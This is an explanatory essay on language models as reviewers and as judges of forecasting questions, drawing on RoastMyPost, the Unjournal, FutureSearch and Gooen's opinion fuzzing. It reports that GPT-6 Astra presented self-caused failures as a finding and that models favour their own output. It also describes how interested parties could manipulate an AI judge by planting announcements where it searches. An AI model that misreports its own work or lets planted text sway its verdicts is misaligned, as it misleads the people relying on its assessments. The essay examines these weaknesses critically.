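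Other errors came from too little searching. The Fact Check rejected Kankyoku's statement that the organisation ICAW used aggressive tactics, apparently because of vague wording on ICAW's website. Gooen said the tool had done a short search and that a smart agent would have searched further, at extra cost. The Fallacy Check doesn't search at all, and in one user's post it flagged the models GPT-5 and Grok 4 as non-existent. Gooen said it was especially likely to make mistakes about anything more recent than the model's training.

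The remaining errors come from the model itself. Kankyoku noted that the sentences just before and after the criticised view made the author's position clear, so the model probably had them in the same chunk. Gooen thought the Fact Check had confused the number of chickens and shrimps killed with the number alive at any one time. More searching would not necessarily prevent this kind of mistake.

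The clearest evidence that chunking doesn't cause every problem came in February 2026 from Anthony DiGiovanni, who had tried the EA Epistemic Auditor and another evaluator, CRIBS, on drafts of philosophical posts. The evaluators' comments objected too much to hedging and labelled points "hidden assumptions" even when the post discussed them openly. When a post argued that some claim had no empirical support, the comments criticised that argument for lacking empirical support. The Auditor reads the whole post, so it had the context it needed. DiGiovanni still found the comments somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand a draft.

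Stronger models should reduce the misreadings, and deeper searching mostly requires more money. Gooen tried the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5 in the Fallacy Check and found the results a little better and the cost much higher. He guessed that a deep review by an agent using a top model might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words. Before QURI moved into maintenance mode, he planned to update RoastMyPost as new models came out and to spend perhaps a third of the year on it.

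### Why most flags can be wrong

A fairly accurate checker can still produce mostly false flags, because most claims in a careful document are true. Take an invented example. A post makes 100 claims, of which 5 are false. The checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It therefore raises 4 correct flags and, on average, 9.5 incorrect ones:

4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30%

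Only about 4 of the 13 or 14 flags are correct. Catching all five errors would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%, while halving the rate of false flags would raise it to 46%. So Gooen's choice to show too many errors leaves a careful author with many false flags to check.

The same checker's flags are much more reliable on a careless document. If 30 of the 100 claims are false, about 77% of its flags are right. This supports one of the uses Gooen proposed, checking reports drafted by a language model. He said such reports often contain invented links and mathematical errors.

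The example also shows why gatekeeping is much harder than polishing. An author can look through 14 flags, fix four errors and ignore the rest. But a post whose 100 claims were all true would still get about ten flags, so a publisher couldn't treat flags as grounds for rejection. Readers also couldn't assume a post was free of errors because its author had fixed everything the checker found. If the checker has an independent 80% chance of catching each false claim, it finds all five only about a third of the time.

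### Longterm Wiki

By early 2026, Gooen's main project was Longterm Wiki, a knowledge base about AI safety organisations and debates. He had a grant from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, to study how language models could evaluate strategy documents. Models wrote the whole wiki, at about $3 to $6 for a basic page and $10 to $30 for a better one, and also rated the pages. Gooen warned readers that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude.

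Longterm Wiki's page *QURI (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute)*, as of March 2026, shows how little such a rating can mean. A panel gave the page a quality score of 48, labelled "Adequate", but also displayed a warning that the page's structure suggested a score of 100. The page seems to have earned its structural score through things that software can count. The panel listed nine tables against a target of about seven, and 51 external links against a target of about nine. Its counts for quotations and accuracy were both zero, which suggests that nothing had yet checked the text against its sources.

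Such a check would have quickly found that the page's timeline wrongly puts the launch of RoastMyPost in 2024, when Gooen announced it on 17 December 2025. The page also has two lists of QURI's board members that don't match, which a model could have noticed without opening any sources. The panel missed both mistakes and reported only the gap between the scores and the formatting of 13 links.

### Comparing models with expert reviewers

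User reports and spot checks can't show whether a model finds the problems an expert would. The Unjournal has started to test this on economics and policy research. Its experts rate each paper on criteria such as strength of evidence, methods, clarity and relevance to global priorities, and write a public evaluation. According to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, the model uses the same criteria to give percentile ratings with uncertainty ranges. It also identifies the paper's main claims and writes a review.

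The Unjournal's *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* reports pilot results for GPT-5.2 Pro on 55 papers, each with at least two human evaluations. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. At that level, a straight-line prediction from the model's ratings would account for roughly a sixth to a third of the variation in the experts' ratings.

That is moderate agreement, but experts also disagree with each other, and the proposal doesn't include a measure of how much. The model is doing about as well as another expert if two experts typically correlate at 0.5, but much worse if they correlate at 0.9. Some of the human evaluations may also have been in the model's training data, because they were already public. The team plans to rule this out by using papers whose evaluations have not yet been published.

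Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. A model that rated every paper 30 points higher than the experts did could still have a perfect correlation with their ratings. The experts rated a 2024 forest regeneration paper by Williams and colleagues at the 50th percentile overall, while GPT-5 Pro rated it at the 87th.

The Unjournal also looked at how many of the experts' main criticisms the model had raised, and the share varied widely between papers. The model covered all three main criticisms of a 2024 paper by Clancy on the benefits and risks of science, and seven of eight for a 2022 paper of expert forecasts by Dullaghan and Zhang. It covered only 40% for a 2025 review of child development studies by Peterman and colleagues. The experts on that paper asked whether a developmental questionnaire was valid in India, while the model's criticisms were mostly about the statistics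 of combining studies. A model that misses problems specific to a field may still help check methods, but the paper would also need an expert.

However, GPT-5 Pro judged what counted as a match, and some of its scores were much too generous. On the forecasting paper, the experts had found a unit conversion error. The model's comment was about the wording of a related question, a problem the authors had already acknowledged. GPT-5 Pro scored this as 90% agreement. On the forest paper, the experts' most important criticism was about predictors that came from the same period as the outcomes. GPT-5 Pro scored this as a 75% match with comments that seem to be about a different issue, whether the results would generalise. The Unjournal's team found these problems by reading the pairs and says people need to check the matching. Until they do, the coverage figures are probably too high.

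In the pilot, the model raised many criticisms that the experts had not. Nobody had yet determined which of these were valid and which were false positives, a question that had also troubled RoastMyPost's users. The team proposed to pay people to check the criticisms for at least 40 papers.

A model's rating of a paper can also depend on who wrote it. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues had models rate 330 papers with the authors' names removed or replaced. The models favoured authors from elite institutions, and prominent men over prominent women, though the summary marks the details as still needing to be checked. Removing names before a review would be an easy precaution.

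Models are still of interest despite these problems because they could save money. The Unjournal spends about $1,700 on each paper, which includes paying two evaluators and managing them. It estimates that this could fall to about $400 if models could reliably replace some of the human effort, with only a few dollars spent on computing.

### Newer models and their own work

The models behind these tests are no longer the strongest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried newer ones on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, that Epoch gave six models in October 2026. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65%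 of the requirements on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. But when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake that a competent reviewer should catch.

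A second round in November included newer versions. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

Epoch mostly tested whether models can do research, which is only indirect evidence of whether they can check it. Models' preference for their own output is more directly relevant, because it is a flaw in how they judge. It matters most when a model assesses text that it or a similar model wrote, as on Longterm Wiki and in QURI's Fermi competition. Gooen also suggested using RoastMyPost to guide automatic revisions of reports drafted by language models. The score could then keep rising as the text came to match the model's preferences,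 even if the research got no better.

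## Language models as judges of forecasting questions, and the problem of unstable verdicts

Forecasts are easier to judge than research because events eventually settle most of them, but somebody still has to decide how each question resolved. A published figure is enough to resolve "Will unemployment exceed 5% in March?", while "Will people generally consider project X a failure in 2026?" needs a judge, so forecasters have to predict how the judge will decide as well as how the project will go.

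Even the answer to a question that looks factual can depend on the judge. a16z crypto's *AI judges scale prediction markets* describes a market with more than $6 million in trades on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Official information pointed to Maduro and credible reporting to the opposition, and traders disagreed bitterly about which should count. a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, uses the case to argue for AI judges.

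### A judge that forecasters can test

In 2024 Gooen proposed naming the judge in the question. The question about project X would become whether a specific LLM-based system, averaged over 20 runs, will judge the project a failure in 2026. Forecasters could test the system beforehand by giving it invented outcomes, such as one in which the project loses its funding but publishes two good papers. After enough trials, they should have a good idea of how it would judge the real outcome.

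The 20 runs reduce the effect of chance. Suppose that, on the evidence available in 2026, the system would return "failure" in 70% of runs. A single run would give the other verdict 30% of the time. With 20 independent runs, more than half would return "failure", and the question would resolve "yes", about 95% of the time. But if the system returns "failure" in only 55% of runs, the question resolves "yes" about 59% of the time, so close cases remain hard to predict.

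This makes the judge more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. A system that always answered "no" would be perfectly predictable. If the named system gives too much weight to confident press releases, forecasters will learn to allow for that. They will then score well partly by predicting what press releases will say, which is of little use to a donor who wants to know whether the project will work.

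Testing also helps anyone who wants to cheat. A trader with money on the outcome, or the project's own staff, could find out which announcements change the verdict and publish them where the system will search. Hiding the prompt would make this harder but also stop honest forecasters from testing the judge. In the Fermi competition, QURI published its prompts and let a human team deduct points for gaming. Using a human team to police gaming here would bring back the unpredictable human judge that Gooen wanted to replace.

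The trials also cover only the futures that forecasters think of. In the Venezuelan case, somebody would have had to test a scenario with a disputed count before the election. And the named system has to remain available until the question resolves, which depends on the company that runs the model.

Gooen also suggested a more modest use, in which a standard system could independently resolve every question on Metaculus and Manifold, and the sites could review any human judge who disagreed with it more often than its known error rate would explain. This requires less trust in the system, but it requires many questions per judge. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a faultless judge will disagree with it on about five questions in 100. A judge would have to disagree on about ten before chance became an unlikely explanation, and many judges never resolve 100 questions.

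Gooen returned to the subject in January 2025 with *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions: An Early Exploration*. A year later, a company that builds AI forecasters followed with a large test.

### FutureSearch's test of automated resolution

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that FutureSearch built to write and resolve forecasting questions. The team started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had agents with web access turn them into 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked each question, and the team kept only those with the top rating for quality, for lack of ambiguity, and for how certainly an agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine. The questions concerned what would happen by the end of 2025, such as whether a drug would win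 approval or whether Coco Gauff would be named tennis player of the year.

In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and one copy used a different prompt. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

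The automated verdict was wrong on four of the 100 questions. One was a "yes" that should have been "no", and one was the reverse. The system should have annulled the other two, meaning cancelled them because nobody could settle them properly. Bosse and colleagues put the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 71% of all the questions resolved "no", so a judge that always answered "no" would have been wrong roughly 30% of the time.

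The system was much worse at recognising that a question had no proper answer. The expert annulled three of the 100 sampled questions, and the system had annulled only one of those. Across the full set, the system annulled five questions, while the expert's sample implies that between 16 and 126 should have been annulled. Claude Opus 4.5 was responsible for all five. The Gemini agents would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. This weakness matters for Gooen's proposal because subjective questions are more likely than these to have no clear answer.

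Other mistakes came from treating a lack of reports as evidence that something hadn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. Answering it means searching a database, which the agents did badly. The Gemini agents found no reports of such additions and got the answer wrong. A lack of reports is good evidence that a high-profile event didn't happen, but weak evidence that an obscure bureaucratic step wasn't taken. That evidence is not much stronger when three agents find nothing than when one does.

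An error rate of 5% is low enough for many uses, but it can matter when forecasters' scores are close. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.01. If the judge wrongly resolves the question as "yes", the score becomes 0.81. Two such mistakes in 100 questions add 0.016 to the average, slightly more than the gap between the two best forecasters in the test, Gemini 3 Pro at 0.134 and GPT-5 at 0.149. Most of this error cancels out if both made similar forecasts, but not if one tends to misread events in the same way as the judge. That is a possible concern here because Gemini 3 Pro was also the main judge.

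The questions seem reasonably good. An estimated 3.9% needed annulling, against about 8% historically on Metaculus, but the interval runs up to 8.4%, so this doesn't show that the automated questions were better. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of them accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Ryan Adler, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) who writes questions for a living, was less impressed by the models in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler 2025). His view is compatible with these results, since FutureSearch's system discarded most of the questions it wrote.

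That filtering also makes the test weaker evidence about subjective questions. FutureSearch removed every question that its agents flagged as ambiguous, so it would probably have removed "Will project X be considered a failure?" The result shows that models can look up most clear answers, but Gooen's standard judge would have to answer questions that have no clear answer.

### Future AIs as graders

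Gooen's plan goes further. A trusted AI would grade today's strategies in ten years, and forecasters would predict those grades now. He also considered dropping the fixed date and waiting until an AI was good enough for people to trust it with the grading.

The future judge would have evidence that nobody has today and might reason much better. But forecasters can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the scheme loses the main advantage of the 20-run proposal. They would have to guess both how the strategy will turn out and what the future judge will value. A forecaster who expects AI companies to train their models to be cautious might predict high grades for cautious strategies, whatever their merits.

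Waiting for a "sufficient" AI doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone would have to design a test of sufficiency, and so decide today what good judgement looks like. A judge with access to the outcome may also rate a reckless strategy highly because it happened to succeed.

Most recommendations will never be followed, which makes grading even harder because the judge has to work out what would have happened if they had been. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that it is less clear how well they handle questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on these. Experts at the institute told Alexander they expected gradual improvement and thought the models were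 still behind the best human forecasters.

Even a correct answer to such a question may not show what a strategy would cause. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so its victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. The institute is studying this difference with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. They could test an AI grader the same way, by comparing its grades with the measured effects of each strategy. A good result would be encouraging, but real policies are harder to judge than moves in a game.

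### Opinion fuzzing

All these schemes need verdicts that don't depend too much on incidental wording or on which model is the judge. Gooen cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that changing only the format of a prompt could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was the most extreme result, and the model is small and now very old.

Current judges are more consistent, but prompts still affect their verdicts. In FutureSearch's test, the two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions (about 4.7%), and each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 to 102 (about 6.7%). On the disputed questions where the Gemini agents had a majority, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the majority 74% of the time.

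The model and the prompt each changed the verdict on one question, which was whether the US transport department would list any awards from a road safety programme on its website between October and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the page in January, found a "last updated" date within the period, and resolved the question without checking further. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded with one prompt that nobody could verify the answer, but with another it found and used archived copies of the page from the right months.

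Opinion fuzzing is Gooen's method for measuring this kind of variation. (In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see where it misbehaves.) A user puts the same question to several models, in many wordings, and asks the models to answer as different people, or personas. In his example, 20 wordings, 5 models and 4 personas make

20 × 5 × 4 = 400 queries.

The question is whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030, and the personas include an energy policy analyst and a climate technology investor. The user averages the answers and also looks for patterns, such as a persona that always gives low estimates. Every wording goes to the same models and personas, so comparing the wordings is fair. But each combination of model, persona and wording gets only one answer, so a single odd answer may be chance.

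The cost is low. Gooen assumes that each query uses 650 tokens of input and 250 of output. Claude Opus 4.5 then cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so 400 queries come to

400 × 650 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.30 for input

400 × 250 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.50 for output

or $3.80 in total. DeepSeek V3.2 would have cost about $0.11. These figures leave little room for evidence or long reasoning. Adding a 10,000-token article to every query would cost another $20 with Claude Opus 4.5 at the same price.

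The solar results are hypothetical. Gooen imagines a median of 62%, a range of 35% to 85%, and a 12-point rise when the prompt asks whether the target "is achievable". He also imagines four answers above 90%, which can't be right if the range stops at 85%. The wording effect is plausible, but it may not be a bias, because a careful forecaster should give a higher probability that a country can reach a target than that it will. The user has to decide which of the two they meant to ask about before correcting for a difference like this.

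Gooen also sketched an adaptive version, in which a model uses 50 queries for a broad sample, looks for anomalies and uses 300 more to investigate them. He had already built a simpler tool that asks various models to rate their agreement with a statement and their confidence. He tried it on the claim that there is at least a 10% chance that the Economist's democracy index will no longer count the United States as a democracy by 2030. Giving the models an article on the subject changed many of their answers, but adding critical comments on the article had little effect. Gooen gave no figures for this, but a judge whose answers change in response to an article and change little in response to criticism of it would be easy to influence.

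### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Gooen's main evidence comes from Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots. The top bot in the last quarter of 2024, pgodzinai, ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. The winner in the second quarter of 2025 combined five runs of three models. In a survey after the 2024 tournament, 76% of prize winners said they had taken a mean or median of repeated runs. An analysis of the 2025 tournament ranked such averaging the second most helpful practice.

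This is good evidence for averaging a handful of forecasts, though the 76% would be more informative alongside the figure for bots that won nothing. It doesn't show that 400 queries are better than eight, or that personas help. Averaging also didn't put those bots ahead of the best human forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters won all four quarterly comparisons by a large margin and were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. By November, Alexander was reporting that specialised AI systems had caught up.

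A bot that everybody can use may make a better standard judge than the best-performing bot. A reply to Gooen under *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* said that pgodzinai's code wasn't public but that Metaculus's simple template bot was. It added that versions of the template bot using o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had done fairly well.

### Why more answers stop helping

Gooen acknowledges that different models make correlated errors, partly because they share training data and methods. He notes that if every model is wrong in the same way, their answers may cluster tightly around the wrong number.

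A standard formula shows how much this matters. Let σ be the typical error of one answer, ρ the correlation between the errors of any two answers, and n the number of answers. The variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The typical error of the average is the square root of this. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. Suppose a single answer is typically wrong by 12 percentage points and ρ is 0.5. Both numbers are invented, since Gooen gives no estimate of either.

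| Answers averaged | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 points | 12.0 points |
| 8 | 4.2 points | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 2.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 400 | 0.6 points | 8.5 points |

If the errors were independent, 400 queries would give an almost exact answer, but with a correlation of 0.5 the error never falls below about 8.5 points, and eight queries give most of the possible improvement. The tournament winners used between five and eight queries, which fits this result.

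The user can't see the shared error in the answers, because it moves them all together. In this example, the 400 answers would typically spread about 8.5 points around their average. Someone who assumed they were independent would divide that by the square root of 400 and report an error of about 0.4 points, when the real error was 20 times as large. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the reported error smaller. To find the shared error, the user has to compare the models' answers with known outcomes on many other questions.

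This makes agreement between AI forecasters weak evidence on its own. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, compares two systems on a question that won't resolve until 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and a rival company's gave 8.8%. A human expert gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguous phrase. Her answer adds some evidence because she is a different kind of forecaster, but people and models can be wrong together. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Averaging forecasts wouldn't correct an error that nearly all forecasters share, though some experts doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

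Correlated errors are less of a problem for Gooen's 20-run judge if it only needs to be predictable. The runs all use one system and probably share most of their mistakes, but forecasters can learn those mistakes in advance. Those mistakes become a serious problem when people treat the verdict as the truth about the project. Using several models from different companies should then help more than extra runs of one model. It would also make the judge harder to manipulate, because a planted article would have to sway most of the models. However, all the models would have to stay available until the question resolves.

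Personas may do less to make errors independent. A model has the same knowledge whether it answers as an investor or as an analyst, and may only imitate what it expects each to think. Gooen warned that personas might not reproduce real disagreements between experts, and wanted them tested before recommending them as a core part of the method.

He also left open what background research the models should do before answering. For the solar question, they could read about grid connections, tariffs, panel prices or tax credits, and each might lead to a different forecast. Opinion fuzzing can show how much a particular report changes the answers, but if nobody finds the report that matters, all 400 answers will leave it out.
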